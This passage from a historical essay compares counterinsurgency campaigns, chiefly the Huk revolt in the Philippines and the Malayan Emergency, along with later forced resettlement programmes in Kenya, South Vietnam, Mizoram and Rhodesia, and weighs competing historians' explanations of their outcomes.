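Magsaysay's best-known reform was the Economic Development Corps, or EDCOR, which offered surrendered and captured Huks their own farms. Army engineers cleared public land on the southern island of Mindanao, far from the fighting, and the first settlers arrived in the spring of 1951. After a short course of re-education, each family received six to ten hectares and help building a house. They bought animals, seed and their first food on credit. In return, they had to farm the land themselves and could not sell or divide it.

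By 1955 EDCOR had moved about 1,200 families, or 5,200 people, from central Luzon. The total includes retired soldiers, whom the army settled among the Huks to keep order. By the army's count, some 16,000 Huks surrendered in the same period, so even if every family had been a Huk family, EDCOR would have given land to at most about one in thirteen of those who surrendered. It could do little for tenants who had never rebelled, and Nueva Ecija alone still had more than 44,000 tenant farms in 1960.

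EDCOR's fame was out of all proportion to this. British officials travelled from Malaya to see the huge generators they had heard powered the settlements, and found small army generators. Some peasants later said they had joined the Huks only to surrender and get a farm. The Huks tried, without much success, to persuade people that the settlements were concentration camps. Philippine officials claimed that 1,500 guerrillas had surrendered or stopped fighting because of EDCOR, and that removing them by force would have taken 30,000 troops. That is twenty soldiers for each guerrilla, a much higher ratio than the government needed in the war as a whole, so the claim looks like publicity.

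A guerrilla may not have known how few farms EDCOR provided. If he believed that the government would give him one instead of shooting him, the scheme could affect his decision whether to surrender, however small it was. That makes EDCOR a very good surrender offer, but not a land reform.

### American help and Huk isolation

In 1950, while still a congressman, Magsaysay went to Washington and came back with $10 million in emergency aid to pay soldiers and informers. The United States then supplied surplus weapons, vehicles and aircraft, and trained Philippine officers. It also gave $94.9 million in non-military aid between 1951 and 1954. The money let the government expand the army while keeping military spending below half its budget.

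American help was limited, partly because of the war in Korea. No American combat units took part, and until about 1953 only two American advisers were allowed to go into the field with Philippine troops. The United States also refused to sell napalm, so the Philippine air force dropped coconut shells filled with petrol. Greenberg thinks this restraint helped, because Filipinos had to win the war themselves and could take the credit.

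One of the two advisers was Edward Lansdale, an American air force intelligence officer. He and Magsaysay became close friends, and Magsaysay moved into Lansdale's guarded house in Manila. They talked late into the night about the causes of the revolt and toured the army together in the mornings. Lansdale helped to set up the intelligence school and encouraged both the small patrols and the tricks meant to make Huks distrust each other. HistoryNet credits the victory largely to these two men. Wurfel, in *The Philippine Agrarian Crisis*, faults a Filipino history of the Huks for leaving out Lansdale's link with the CIA. *Magsaysay and the Huks*, a 2021 column in The Philippine Star, accepts that Magsaysay liked his American connection but insists that he was his own man. Some of the changes do seem to have come from Magsaysay's own past. He told his generals to do to the Huks whatever had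 hurt him most when he was a guerrilla.

The Huks had no foreign patron. Roxas claimed that Chinese communists were shipping them arms, but Greenberg finds little evidence for it. Taruc set up a secret base on the Pacific coast to receive weapons from friendly submarines, which apparently never came. His men fought with rifles left over from the war, stolen, or bought on the black market in Manila. They were on an island, so they could not escape the army by crossing a border. Their sanctuaries were a mountain, a swamp and the forests of the Sierra Madre, and after 1950 the army could enter all three.

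### Reform or pressure?

Lansdale and the official American histories credit Magsaysay's reforms, backed by American aid, with winning over the people whose support had sustained the Huks. Greenberg gives the fullest statement of this view, but his account is not independent of Lansdale, who read the draft, corrected it and endorsed its conclusions. Other writers put more weight on force, including the political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton, who compares this war with several others. They argue that the arrests broke up the leadership and that a much larger army wore down guerrillas who could not replace their weapons.

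The first explanation fails if reform means land reform, because tenancy, the grievance most often given for the revolt, was getting worse as the revolt collapsed. Kerkvliet found that the share of Nueva Ecija's farms run by tenants rose from 66 per cent in 1939 to 77 per cent in 1960, and from 76 to 93 per cent in the district of Talavera.

The Huks' isolation alone cannot explain why they began to lose either, because they were just as isolated in 1948, when they were winning. Their isolation probably explains why they could not recover later. The arrests fit the timing better, since they came less than seven weeks after Magsaysay took office, before most of his changes could have had much effect. But the arrests left the rural organisation largely intact, and Taruc had already quarrelled with the men who were arrested.

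Greenberg's figures suggest that hardly anyone joined the Huks after 1950. The Huks had about 15,000 fighters that year and had lost nearly 13,000 to combat or surrender by the beginning of 1953. Without new recruits, about 2,000 would have remained, and American advisers put the number that April at 2,300. These figures come from an army that wanted to look successful, and some of the people it counted may have been helpers who never carried a gun. But even if the figures are far off, recruitment was much lower than when constabulary raids were driving people to join.

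More patrols can explain why losses rose, but not so easily why recruits stopped coming, since the patrols of 1946 to 1950 had the opposite effect. The most obvious difference is the soldiers' conduct. Many tenants had joined to protect themselves, and that reason weakened once troops paid for their rice and Magsaysay answered complaints. Fear and calculation must have mattered too, because few people join a side that is visibly losing. Of the reforms, the army's probably mattered most, and it worked together with the arrests and the extra battalions. Since these changes all came within about a year, nobody can measure their separate effects.

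### Taruc's surrender and the next revolt

By early 1954 fewer than 2,000 Huks remained, and most of their raids were for food. In February the army began its largest operation of the war, which used more than 5,000 troops for 211 days and removed 185 guerrillas. Taruc surrendered on 17 May to Benigno "Ninoy" Aquino, a young assistant to President Magsaysay, and many of his followers then did the same. A court sentenced Taruc to twelve years in prison. At the end of 1955 the army estimated that fewer than 1,000 guerrillas were still at large, living mainly by banditry.

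Magsaysay died in a plane crash in March 1957. His system had depended heavily on his habit of turning up at outposts and reading people's complaints, and the landlords had kept their land. In 1969, fifteen years after Taruc surrendered, a new revolt began among tenants on the plain where the Huks had fought. A new Communist Party founded the New People's Army there, in Tarlac province, and a commander from the remnants of the Huks led its first fighters. The army spread to much of the country and was still fighting more than fifty years later. The revolt also had causes of its own, including the dictatorship that President Ferdinand Marcos imposed in 1972.

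## Malaya, 1948–1960: resettlement, food denial and independence

Two years after the Huk revolt began, communists in British-ruled Malaya started a similar war. Like the Huks, they had fought the Japanese and hidden some of their weapons, and they lived largely on what farmers gave them. The British went much further than Magsaysay in attacking that supply, moving more than half a million people into guarded settlements and controlling their food. The guerrillas lost, but historians disagree about whether this control of the population mattered more than better government, fear or the guerrillas' own mistakes.

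### The guerrillas and their suppliers

The Malayan Communist Party had led the main resistance to the Japanese, and British aircraft had dropped weapons to its fighters. The fighters disbanded in December 1945 and handed in many of their guns. Komer (1972) writes in *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect* that they undoubtedly kept the popular ones, such as pistols, carbines and Sten guns. Robert Komer had run the American pacification programme in Vietnam and wrote about Malaya with that war in mind.

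In the spring of 1948 the party's leaders decided to kill more strike-breakers and other opponents, and to prepare for a full revolt later. The government declared a state of emergency on 18 June, before the party was ready. The historian Karl Hack, in Economic History of Malaya's *The Emergency 1948–1960*, writes that the party then had no more than a dozen or two armed men in each state. Many of its wartime fighters soon returned to the jungle and formed the Malayan Races' Liberation Army, which historians now usually call the Malayan National Liberation Army.

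Komer's best guess is that there were 12,000 guerrillas in 1948, but this seems too high. He also reports that the government had counted 6,500 wartime fighters and that about 60 per cent of them rejoined, which would make about 4,000 guerrillas, roughly half the peak of 1950–51.

A civilian network called the Min Yuen, or People's Movement, brought the guerrillas food, medicine, money, information and recruits. It worked in small cells whose members knew little about one another. The British estimated in 1952 that it had about 11,000 active workers, roughly a third of them armed. Komer believes it got most of its supplies by coercion and extortion. But the party also had real support, and Hack puts the number of sympathisers as high as a million.

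The Min Yuen worked mainly among the "squatters", about half a million Chinese who farmed along the edge of the jungle without legal title. Many had gone there during the war to escape the Japanese or to grow enough to eat. Officials and police rarely visited them, and in 1948 only 228 of Malaya's 10,000 policemen were Chinese. About 70 per cent of the guerrillas reportedly came from the squatters and labourers at the jungle's edge.

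The party planned a war in Mao's style. Small bands would fight first, then set up bases in "liberated areas", and finally surround the towns. A captured party document told members to expect a long holding operation. John Strachey, the British war secretary, summarised the document for a Cabinet committee in May 1950, in a note reprinted in Stockwell's *Malaya* (1995). The party hoped to ruin Malaya as a source of income for the West and to tie down Western troops. It also expected an economic crisis in the capitalist countries to impoverish Malayans and drive them towards communism, so its strategy depended on the price of rubber as well as on British patience.

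### Sweeps, burnings and deportations

The British were not ready either. Corum's *Training Indigenous Forces in Counterinsurgency* (2006) finds that the Gurkha battalions, more than half of the garrison, were full of recruits who had not finished basic training. None of the British units had trained for jungle warfare. The government expanded the police to 50,000 by 1951 but gave the new men very little training.

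Soldiers and police knew almost nothing about who the guerrillas were or where they camped, so they swept whole districts and put pressure on the squatters, burning huts and shooting at people who ran away. In December 1948 a patrol of Scots Guards detained a group of rubber tappers and their families near Batang Kali, in the state of Selangor. The soldiers staged mock executions to frighten them into confessing, then shot 24 unarmed men, most of the men in the village. Hack thinks nobody will ever know for certain whether the patrol planned the killings or one man fired and others followed. He regards the killings as the extreme result of treating all rural Chinese as potential enemies.

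In January 1949 the army ordered its men to shout before they fired. After that, the government relied more on detention. Under Emergency Regulation 17D, police and soldiers rounded up the entire population of 16 rural areas that year. By the end of the Emergency the government had also deported more than 30,000 people, nearly all of them Chinese and most of them before the end of 1952. Some of those deported were relatives of suspects.

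These methods had some military success. The party sent a new regiment to the remote north in 1949 to found a base, but it ran out of food and had to reduce its numbers. Another force gathered in Pahang, a large state in the centre of the country, and launched attacks with 100 to 200 men until British troops inflicted heavy losses on it. But RUSI's *Extracting Counterinsurgency lessons* points out that the sweeps and group punishments that broke up the larger bands also alienated civilians and brought the guerrillas more recruits.

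The party learned from its defeats and in November 1949 adopted a slower plan, under which it would hide enough food in each state to support a force of a hundred or more. By early 1950 its fighters were attacking isolated police posts, and in February they overran one at Bukit Kepong in Johore, the southernmost state. British officials in Malaya believed they were losing.

### The Briggs Plan

Lieutenant-General Sir Harold Briggs arrived in April 1950 to fill the new post of Director of Operations. He toured the country for several weeks and presented a plan on 24 May, which Stockwell prints in full. Briggs reasoned that the guerrillas could not live without the Min Yuen, and that the Min Yuen survived because people did not trust the government to protect them and so would not give information. He therefore proposed to secure the places where people lived before trying to destroy the guerrillas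 in the jungle.

Briggs began with the chain of command. A Federal War Council set policy. Its members were Briggs, the senior civil servants for administration and defence, the police commissioner, and the commanders of the army and air force. In each state, the chief minister, his British adviser, the police chief and the army commander sat on a war executive committee, and similar committees ran the war in the districts. A policeman's report about a food collector could then reach the local army commander without passing through separate headquarters in the capital. But Briggs had no authority over the civil service, and officials often moved slowly.

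Resettlement came next, starting in Johore on 1 June 1950. According to BiblioAsia (2019), soldiers and police usually surrounded a squatter area before dawn, then moved everyone out with their belongings. They often burned the houses and crops left behind. Officials had expected to move fewer than 300,000 people but eventually moved about 573,000 into 480 settlements. Employers also gathered a similar number of plantation workers and miners into compact housing that guards could protect. In all, the two programmes moved more than a million people, in a country of five to six million.

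The government could afford this because the Korean War, which broke out in the same month that resettlement began, quadrupled the price of rubber and doubled that of tin. Malaya's revenue roughly doubled. Until then, Komer writes, the government had checked each month whether it could pay the next month's salaries. In 1950 and 1951 it met the whole cost of the Emergency from current revenue. The boom also brought nearly full employment, when the party had been waiting for an economic crisis.

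Briggs wanted a police post in every populated area, with a radio because guerrillas could easily cut telephone lines. He also asked for roads to isolated places, more district officers, schools and clinics. The threat of punishment supported these measures, and from June 1950 the death sentence was mandatory for anyone convicted of collecting food or money for the guerrillas.

With the people under guard, the army was to clear the country from south to north. Some troops would stay in each state to support the police, while striking forces moved from one state to the next. The striking forces would control the jungle within about five hours' journey of places where guerrillas might get supplies. The guerrillas would have to fight them there, break up or leave. Briggs expected to clear Johore by November 1950 and thought the army might be able to withdraw some troops during 1951. But he warned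 that the revolt could revive quickly, even after an apparent victory, and that withdrawing troops too soon would be dangerous.

Briggs's timetable failed. In August 1950 the Communist Party issued a guide to fighting resettlement, and its men began killing people who cooperated with the British. From July 1950 to December 1951 the guerrillas caused 450 to 500 incidents a month, the highest level of the war. On 6 October 1951 they ambushed and killed the High Commissioner, Sir Henry Gurney. Briggs left Malaya in December. *Debating the Malayan Emergency* (2025) quotes the historian John Coates, who thought that Briggs's plan then "seemed to be in ruins".

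### Life in the New Villages

The settlements, which the government called New Villages from 1952, caused much of the trouble. Officials had built them in a hurry, without enough trained staff, building supplies or earth-moving machines. John Humphrey, who studied them in the 1960s, found that many flooded constantly and had few taps for drinking water. Farmers often got too little land. By late 1951 some settlements were close to shutting down.

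The resettlement villages did not keep the guerrillas out very well either. Anthony Short, who wrote the official history, found that very few were complete in 1951. Many had no proper fence or lighting, so the guerrillas might only have to walk further for supplies. By the end of 1952, the government had installed perimeter lights in only 17 of the 180 villages that needed them. Some members of the Home Guard, a part-time force of local men, had only batons. Tan Cheng Lock, a leading anti-communist Chinese politician, called the use of unarmed guards "a farce".

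Conditions improved from mid-1952, when officials gave more attention to the quality of the villages and less to the number of people they had moved. They added schools, community halls, and permanent or visiting medical teams. Some villages elected councils, and by 1954 nearly a third could raise a local tax. The improvements annoyed many Malays, whose own villages had not received such services.

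The party called the settlements concentration camps, and some historians still do. The term fairly describes how the government confined people in the early years. The army forced them into the settlements without trial, often behind barbed wire, and could shoot anyone found outside during the curfew, though the inhabitants went out to work by day. But the term is misleading if it suggests mass death, because far fewer people died than in the South African camps. Hack accepts that critics are right to condemn the worst early conditions, but points out that many squatters had few services before the move. Many of the villages outlasted the war, and by the early 2000s they had more than 1.65 million inhabitants.

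### The October 1951 directives

In October 1951, with attacks still near their peak, the party's Central Committee changed its strategy. It told its fighters to stop harming ordinary people's livelihoods and to attack mainly military targets, in groups of a dozen or fewer. Some guerrillas would leave their units to help the Min Yuen. Others would move deeper into the jungle, grow their own food and rely more on the Orang Asli, the aboriginal peoples who lived there. The committee indefinitely postponed its plan for permanent bases.

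Incidents then fell sharply, especially from about March 1952. The party had ordered fewer attacks four months before General Sir Gerald Templer took over as High Commissioner in February 1952, but its units had no radios, and couriers took a long time to carry the orders through the jungle. Because the sharpest fall came just after Templer arrived, it was easy to credit him with it. The British did not capture a copy of the orders until late 1952, so for most of that year they did not know the party had ordered the lull.

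Economic History of Malaya cites Hack's explanation for the directives, which is that the party's 1949 plan required food for large forces, but people in the settlements could smuggle out only small amounts. Chin Peng, the party's leader, later recalled that fences, floodlights and searches had threatened the guerrillas' survival.

*Debating the Malayan Emergency* disputes this. Most settlements did not yet have the fences and floodlights that Chin Peng remembered. He also had reason to blame British strength for a failure that others blamed on his leadership. A party document from June 1951 had declared the Briggs Plan a failure. Of the nearly 250 guerrillas who surrendered in 1950 and 1951, none gave hunger as the reason. More than half said they disliked the party's policies, and over 40 per cent cited quarrels inside the movement or a sense of hopelessness.

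The article blames the party's own violence, as do most historians who have studied its documents closely. Guerrillas had slashed the rubber trees that villagers tapped for a living, set fire to buses, taken identity cards and murdered villagers who would not help. From 1949 the party had tried to win people over partly by frightening them, and its supply workers complained that this made even routine work difficult.

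The surrender figures are good evidence that the guerrillas were not yet starving in 1951. They are weaker evidence about what the leaders feared, because a commander may see a shortage coming before his men go hungry. The two explanations also overlap, since some of the violence that cost the party support was an attempt to stop Briggs's resettlement programme. Even so, the loss of support probably mattered more to the party's decision than any shortage of food.

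### How food denial worked

Templer was both High Commissioner and Director of Operations, so he could give orders to officials whom Briggs could only ask. He could be very harsh. At Tanjong Malim, a town north of Kuala Lumpur, the authorities had rationed rice to stop people feeding the guerrillas. When that failed, Templer halved the ration and imposed a 22-hour curfew, punishing everyone in the town, including those who had given the guerrillas nothing.

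Later food-denial operations were more selective, though they too restricted whole communities. The police and army developed the method in Pahang between 1953 and 1955, choosing one district at a time and staying there for months. Hack describes the stages of these operations in Economic History of Malaya.

Special Branch, the police intelligence service, began by plotting the guerrillas' movements and working out who was helping them. It used some surrendered guerrillas to help find their former comrades.

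Then the police arrested the known helpers and tightened the controls on food. Rationing left families with less to spare. Guards at the village gates searched people leaving for work at dawn, to stop rubber tappers from hiding rice near the trees for someone to collect. Home Guards at checkpoints searched vehicles. The arrests made these controls more effective because the guerrillas had to approach new suppliers, any of whom might inform on them.

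As their stores ran down, the guerrillas had to leave the deep jungle and contact villagers and rubber tappers. Soldiers could then ambush them near the settlements and along the paths they were likely to use, instead of searching the whole forest. *Resettlement and Food Control in Malaya* (Sunderland, 1964) uses a case study to show how hunger and military pressure together broke the guerrillas' will to fight.

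Some of the survivors surrendered, and their information helped the police find others. The authorities could then destroy the party committee that ran the district, along with its fighting unit. Without a committee, the party had nobody to organise a new supply network when the troops moved on. By early 1955 these operations had cleared most of Pahang. That January Osman China, a party propaganda expert, surrendered there and urged his old comrades in a leaflet to do the same.

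The government also attacked the guerrillas' other sources of food. Troops destroyed the gardens they had planted in the jungle, and aircraft sprayed some crops with herbicide. The army built forts there to compete for the support of the Orang Asli.

From September 1953 the government declared districts with few incidents "White Areas" and relaxed food controls and other restrictions there. Residents risked having the restrictions tightened again if the guerrillas came back. Districts where the party was still strong remained "Black Areas", and the large operations moved to them in turn.

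Special Branch made this possible, but took years to become effective. In 1948 it had very few Chinese speakers. As late as 1952 it could name many of the party's leaders but knew little about what they intended. Informers became more useful as more people lived within reach of the police. The government also offered rewards for the surrender of guerrillas, as Magsaysay did for the Huks, and publicised its good treatment of those who gave up. Komer thinks Special Branch contributed far more to the result than its small size would suggest.

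### What the figures show

The available figures measure different things and do not all fall at the same speed.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, as a yearly rate | 5,400–6,000 (July 1950–December 1951) | About 1,200 (early 1953) |
| Guerrilla strength | Over 7,000 (1951) | About 2,000 (1957) |
| Surrenders | Nearly 250 (1950 and 1951 together) | 2,702 (total for 1948–1960) |

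Incidents fell by roughly four-fifths in little more than a year, but the guerrilla force took about six years to shrink by a similar proportion. The party had told its men to attack less often, so the fall in incidents overstates the damage the government had done by 1953. The size of the guerrilla force is the better measure, although officials could only estimate it.

From December 1950 to December 1953 the guerrillas suffered 70 to 100 casualties a month, or about 1,000 a year. The guerrillas' decline suggests that they could not replace these losses, probably in part because the arrests and guarded villages kept recruits from reaching them.

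By 1960, 6,710 guerrillas had been killed and 1,287 captured, not counting those who surrendered. The war killed more than 10,500 people in all, or about one in 500 inhabitants. Guerrilla attacks killed or wounded 1,055 civilians in 1950 alone.

At the peak the government had up to 40,000 soldiers, 67,000 police and 250,000 Home Guards, more than forty for every guerrilla, though most of them were part-time. Komer calls the campaign cheap because it cost less than $800 million over twelve years and Malaya paid most of that from its own revenue. Britain, still short of money after the Second World War, could not easily have paid for a more expensive one. But Komer's figure counts government spending and leaves out the losses of the people whom resettlement deprived of their homes and crops.

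### Citizenship, elections and independence

Many Chinese had little reason to support the government in 1948. Britain had planned to make most of them citizens, but gave way to Malay protests and adopted a narrower rule that February. In 1952 it extended citizenship to most people born in Malaya with at least one parent born there. This gave them a stake in the country and protected them from deportation, which applied only to non-citizens.

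Chinese opponents of the communists founded the Malayan Chinese Association in 1949. Its members worked to improve life in the New Villages, and the guerrillas murdered about 300 of them during the Emergency. Study of Internal Conflict's *Malaya 1947–60* (2025) credits the association with persuading many Chinese to take part in the new state, which further isolated the communists. The British hoped for parties that would unite all races, but the association joined the main Malay party to contest the Kuala Lumpur election of February 1952, and their partnership grew into a national Alliance. The Alliance won the first federal election in 1955, and its leader, Tunku Abdul Rahman, became chief minister.

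Chin Peng came out of the jungle in December 1955 to negotiate with Rahman at Baling, in the north. The government offered an amnesty. Chin Peng wanted the Communist Party to be legal again and his fighters to return home without screening by the authorities. Rahman refused, and the talks collapsed. His firmness reassured the British, who gave Alliance ministers control of internal security in early 1956.

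Malaya became independent in August 1957, much sooner than British officials had planned. In June 1950, the senior British representative in the region told a conference that they had been planning for independence in about 25 years, though he already thought events would force a faster pace. Chin Peng later claimed that his revolt had brought independence forward. Hack doubts this, and thinks the timing depended mainly on whether Malay and Chinese politicians could agree on how to share power.

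Independence damaged the revolt more than any concession under British rule could have. The party could no longer claim to be fighting to end colonial rule, and an elected Malayan government was now asking the party's fighters to surrender. Many did in 1957 and 1958, some in large groups. In 1958 the party reduced its operations and sent home much of its force on the Thai border. The government ended the Emergency on 31 July 1960.

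### Control, persuasion or coercion?

Hack believes that Briggs and Gurney turned the war against the guerrillas between 1950 and 1952, before Templer's changes could have had much effect, and that Templer and his successors made an existing system work better. *The Briggs Plan* (Hack, 2021) describes Briggs and Gurney's aim as "geodemographic" control, meaning control over people, the places where they lived and the things they used, especially food. Searches at the gate also gave villagers an excuse to refuse the guerrillas, since they could truthfully say that they had no way to bring out rice.

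Other historians give Templer more credit. Richard Stubbs's 1989 book on the Emergency emphasises the campaign for "hearts and minds", the phrase associated with Templer. Kumar Ramakrishna argues that Templer restored officials' morale and won the trust of rural Chinese. Much of the evidence about the villages supports this view. The settlements of 1951 were too poorly built and guarded for officials to control the inhabitants, and became effective only after the government had trained more staff and provided better services.

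It is harder to show that people changed sides because they liked the government. Clinics and schools improved during the same years as fences, lighting and police training, and these security measures made the villages easier to control. According to Small Wars Journal, the army had no mission to win hearts and minds, and left the protection of civilians to the police. Malaya is therefore a poor example of an army that won by being popular, though the government may still have won people over, since officials and policemen had far more contact with villagers than soldiers did.

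A third group stresses coercion. Huw Bennett argues that the violence of 1948–49 reflected a deliberate strategy of frightening rural Chinese, not just indiscipline. David French titled his article on British methods in this period "Nasty Not Nice". Their work usefully corrects kindly accounts of the war, because every later reform depended on forced removal, detention without trial and the death penalty. But guerrilla recruitment rose during the harshest period. The coercion that helped the government most stopped people from supplying the guerrillas, and the killing of unarmed men at Batang Kali did nothing to cut off those supplies.

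These explanations are more compatible than the debate suggests. Resettlement brought people within reach of the police, but it did not work well until the government spent money on the villages and trained staff to run them. Better police work then made food denial possible. Citizenship and independence gave Chinese Malayans an alternative to the party. Judging by the order of events, Briggs deserves credit for the method and Templer for making it work. Both would probably have taken longer without the rubber boom.

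The guerrillas also had severe handicaps. More than 90 per cent of them and their supporters were Chinese, in a country where Chinese made up about 38 per cent of the population. Few Malays joined, partly because Chinese guerrillas and Malays had killed one another in 1945 and 1946. The party received no material help from abroad. Its previous leader, Lai Tek, had been an informer for the British, the French and the Japanese, and Chin Peng was only 23 when he replaced him. Humphrey concluded that the communists had lost the war more than the British had won it. This probably goes too far, because the revolt grew in 1950 despite the same handicaps.

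### The remnant in Thailand

Chin Peng's Central Committee had moved to the Thai border by 1953, and the last guerrillas took refuge on the Thai side. This sanctuary let the party survive, but it was far from most of the people the party needed to feed its fighters and replace its losses. With China's encouragement, the party began rebuilding its forces in 1962. From about 1968 to 1975 it again carried out ambushes and assassinations in Malaysia, as the enlarged country was now called, but it never threatened the government as it had in 1950. Its remaining fighters made peace with Malaysia and Thailand in December 1989, more than 41 years after the Emergency began.

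## Copies of the Malayan method, from Kenya to Vietnam and Rhodesia

Between 1954 and 1978, governments in Kenya, South Vietnam, north-east India and Rhodesia moved civilians into guarded villages, using Malaya as a model. These cases help show whether resettlement can defeat an insurgency by itself, which is unclear from Malaya alone because the British there also benefited from a rubber boom, faced an isolated enemy and could promise independence.

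### From campaign to doctrine

Robert Thompson did the most to turn the Malayan campaign into rules for other governments. He had worked on Briggs's staff and later became the senior civil servant in Malaya's defence ministry. His 1966 book, *Defeating Communist Insurgency*, set out five principles. A government should have a clear political aim, act within the law, follow an overall plan, put defeating political subversion ahead of killing guerrillas, and secure its base areas first. Thompson thought resettlement was useful only as part of a wider plan, and it is not one of the five principles.

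In 1964 Riley Sunderland wrote five RAND studies of the Malayan campaign for the Defense Department, covering the army, the chain of command, intelligence, food control and the effort to win over civilians. Robert Komer's 1972 study for RAND put more weight on management. He admired how the British had brought soldiers, police and officials into one system, which the Americans had failed to do for most of their war in Vietnam.

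These works appeared too late to guide the first copies of the Malayan method. Britain began moving people in Kenya during the Malayan war, and South Vietnam's much larger programme had collapsed before Sunderland's studies appeared.

### Kenya

The Mau Mau revolt grew mainly among the Kikuyu of central Kenya, many of whom had lost land to white settlers. The colonial government declared an emergency in October 1952. From June 1954 it forced roughly a million people into more than 800 guarded villages, most of them within about eighteen months. That was nearly twice as many people as the British resettled in Malaya, and it took less time.

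Families had to build the new villages themselves and dig defensive ditches under guard. Curfews kept them from their fields, and many went hungry. The government held tens of thousands of suspects in camps without trial. Bailey (2013), in *Countering-insurgency*, lists food control, collective punishment, detention and curfews among the measures that supported protected villages in the colonial campaigns. He gives much of the credit to the police and their Special Branch, though most of the people he interviewed were former policemen.

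The fighters in Kenya's forests had few proper guns, no foreign supplier and no friendly country to retreat to. By the end of 1956 the government had defeated them militarily. Bailey concludes that political solutions ended the insurgencies he studied, but in Kenya the main concessions came after most of the fighting. Britain did not grant independence until December 1963.

### South Vietnam's strategic hamlets

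President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam had already tried resettlement. In 1959 his government began gathering groups of 300 to 500 families into "agrovilles", which were supposed to give them schools and services while keeping them under control. Peasants complained of dishonest officials, long walks to their fields and separation from their family graves. The communist insurgents, the Viet Cong, exploited this anger, and Diem slowed the scheme in 1960. All the earlier resettlement schemes in the country had failed for similar reasons, according to *Strategic Hamlet Program, 1961-63*, part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that the US Defense Department compiled later in the 1960s.

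Thompson came to Saigon in 1961 as head of a British advisory mission. In November he gave Diem a plan for the Mekong Delta, a populous region with relatively few regular Viet Cong units. The army would disrupt the Viet Cong while police protected the villages and the villagers organised their own defence. People in safer areas would live in lightly guarded "strategic hamlets". Areas under stronger Viet Cong influence, particularly near the Cambodian border, would need heavier defences and more relocation. Once people were safe, the government could begin the economic and social improvements that Thompson regarded as the plan's real aim.

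General Lionel McGarr, the chief American military adviser, thought the plan too slow and wanted the army to be more aggressive instead of spending its time guarding villages. He also complained that Thompson was applying Malayan experience to a very different country. By late 1961 the Viet Cong had an estimated 25,000 regular troops and another 17,000 guerrillas, several times as many fighters as the Malayan communists ever had.

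The allies soon agreed on strategic hamlets, but for different reasons. American civilian officials hoped better local government would win over the peasants. Diem wanted American money without American control. Some of his officers had tried to overthrow him in 1960, so he divided authority between the generals and the province chiefs, whom he had chosen. This made a coup harder to organise, but it also prevented the close cooperation the British had built in Malaya.

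Diem started outside the Delta. The first operation with American backing, Operation Sunrise, began on 22 March 1962 in Binh Duong, a province north of Saigon where the government controlled only 10 of 46 villages. The Viet Cong slipped into the jungle. Officials persuaded 70 families to move and forced another 135 from their homes, then burned the old houses. The Americans had provided $300,000 in local currency to help the settlers, but officials withheld most of it until they were sure the families would stay. The 205 families included only 120 men of fighting age, which suggests that many of the other men had joined the Viet Cong.

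Diem's brother, Ngo Dinh Nhu, pushed the programme across the whole country. By April 1962 the government claimed 1,300 finished hamlets, and by the end of September it claimed 3,225, with 4.3 million inhabitants, a third of the population. By those figures it was finishing more than ten hamlets a day, whereas Malaya had needed years to make 480 settlements work.

Many of the Vietnamese hamlets were existing villages with some new defences, so the 4.3 million cannot be compared directly with the numbers moved in Malaya or Kenya. According to a book chapter summarised on Perlego's *strategic hamlet program* page, the government forcibly moved tens of thousands of people. Broken promises and forced labour on the defences also angered people who did not have to move. Colonel Pham Ngoc Thao, who helped run the programme, was secretly working for the communists, and by some accounts he deliberately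 made it expand too fast.

Some hamlets did well at first. Near Ca Mau, in the far south, a regimental commander moved 11,000 people into nine hamlets in an area the Viet Cong had almost entirely controlled. By May 1962 the insurgents had not attacked any of the hamlets, and the inhabitants were glad to be free of Viet Cong taxes.

The national figures also looked good. American estimates put 54 per cent of the rural population under effective government control in April 1963, up from 47 per cent the previous July. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, noted that the Viet Cong had overrun fewer than 0.2 per cent of the hamlets and took this as a sign that people felt safe there. Thompson later argued that the lack of attacks showed the Viet Cong were already inside. The statistics on construction and attacks did not show what was happening in the hamlets, so neither interpretation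 is reliable on those figures alone.

In September 1963 a general and a diplomat returned from Vietnam and gave President Kennedy such different accounts that he asked whether they had visited the same country. The general thought the military campaign was going well, but the diplomat thought the government was losing the political struggle. Diem's troops had fired on Buddhist demonstrators in May, and the protests and repression that followed had weakened him badly.

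On 1 November a group of generals overthrew Diem, and he and Nhu were killed. Many people who had wanted to leave the hamlets now went home, and the Viet Cong overran other hamlets, some of which hardly resisted. In a December memorandum reprinted in *Excerpt from the Pentagon Papers (1963–1964)*, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, reported that the new rulers had no clear idea what to do with the programme. They tried to revive it in 1964 as "New Life Hamlets", with little success.

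Most American officials blamed the programme's collapse on poor defences and reckless expansion. As the Pentagon Papers point out, these explain why the Viet Cong could take particular hamlets, but not why the whole programme failed. Diem's refusal to reform and the peasants' hatred of resettlement seem better explanations. But a better-run programme might also have failed, and the Pentagon Papers compare their finding on counterinsurgency doctrine to the Scottish verdict of "not proved". Malaya gives some reason to think better management would have helped. Many people hated resettlement there too, but the government lasted long enough to train guards and repair the worst villages.

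### Mizoram

India used resettlement against the Mizo National Front, which rebelled in February 1966 for the independence of the Mizo hills, on the borders of Burma and East Pakistan. The army first tried to station 20 men at every village, but there were too many villages and the country was too rugged. In early 1967 it moved about 52,000 people into 18 roadside centres in ten weeks. By 1970 officials had moved about 236,000 people, roughly 80 per cent of the rural population, into just over a hundred centres.

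Soldiers burned the old villages and kept people in new ones behind bamboo fences, with identity cards and a night curfew. At one centre they forced villagers at gunpoint to sign a statement saying they had asked to move and had burned their own homes. The government built schools and roads, but many people could no longer reach enough farmland. In one year the district produced 35,000 tonnes of food but needed 75,000.

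Grouping made it harder for the rebels to get food and gave the army more freedom to operate. But the rebels had a refuge in East Pakistan, and the hunger and abuse in the centres led more people to support them. They lost that refuge when East Pakistan became Bangladesh in 1971, but carried on from Burma. The war ended only in 1986, when the Front accepted statehood for Mizoram within India instead of independence, and its leader, Laldenga, became chief minister. By then most of the restrictions on the villages had been gone for more than a decade.

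### Rhodesia

Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid Black majority rule. Its main guerrilla enemies had support from China or the Soviet Union and bases in neighbouring countries. The government began using protected villages on a large scale in 1974, when it moved nearly 50,000 people in the Chiweshe district into them in about six weeks. By the highest estimates, it eventually moved 750,000 people.

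Many of the villages were crowded, dirty and far from people's fields. Officials spent much less on services than on fences, and the guards were often badly trained. The villages caused the guerrillas some trouble in a few districts, but Mozambique's independence in 1975 gave the guerrillas another long border to cross. In 1978 the Rhodesian government let people leave many of the villages, partly to win support for a settlement with moderate Black politicians. The war lasted until the end of 1979, and Robert Mugabe, a guerrilla leader, won the election that followed.

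### What separated success from failure

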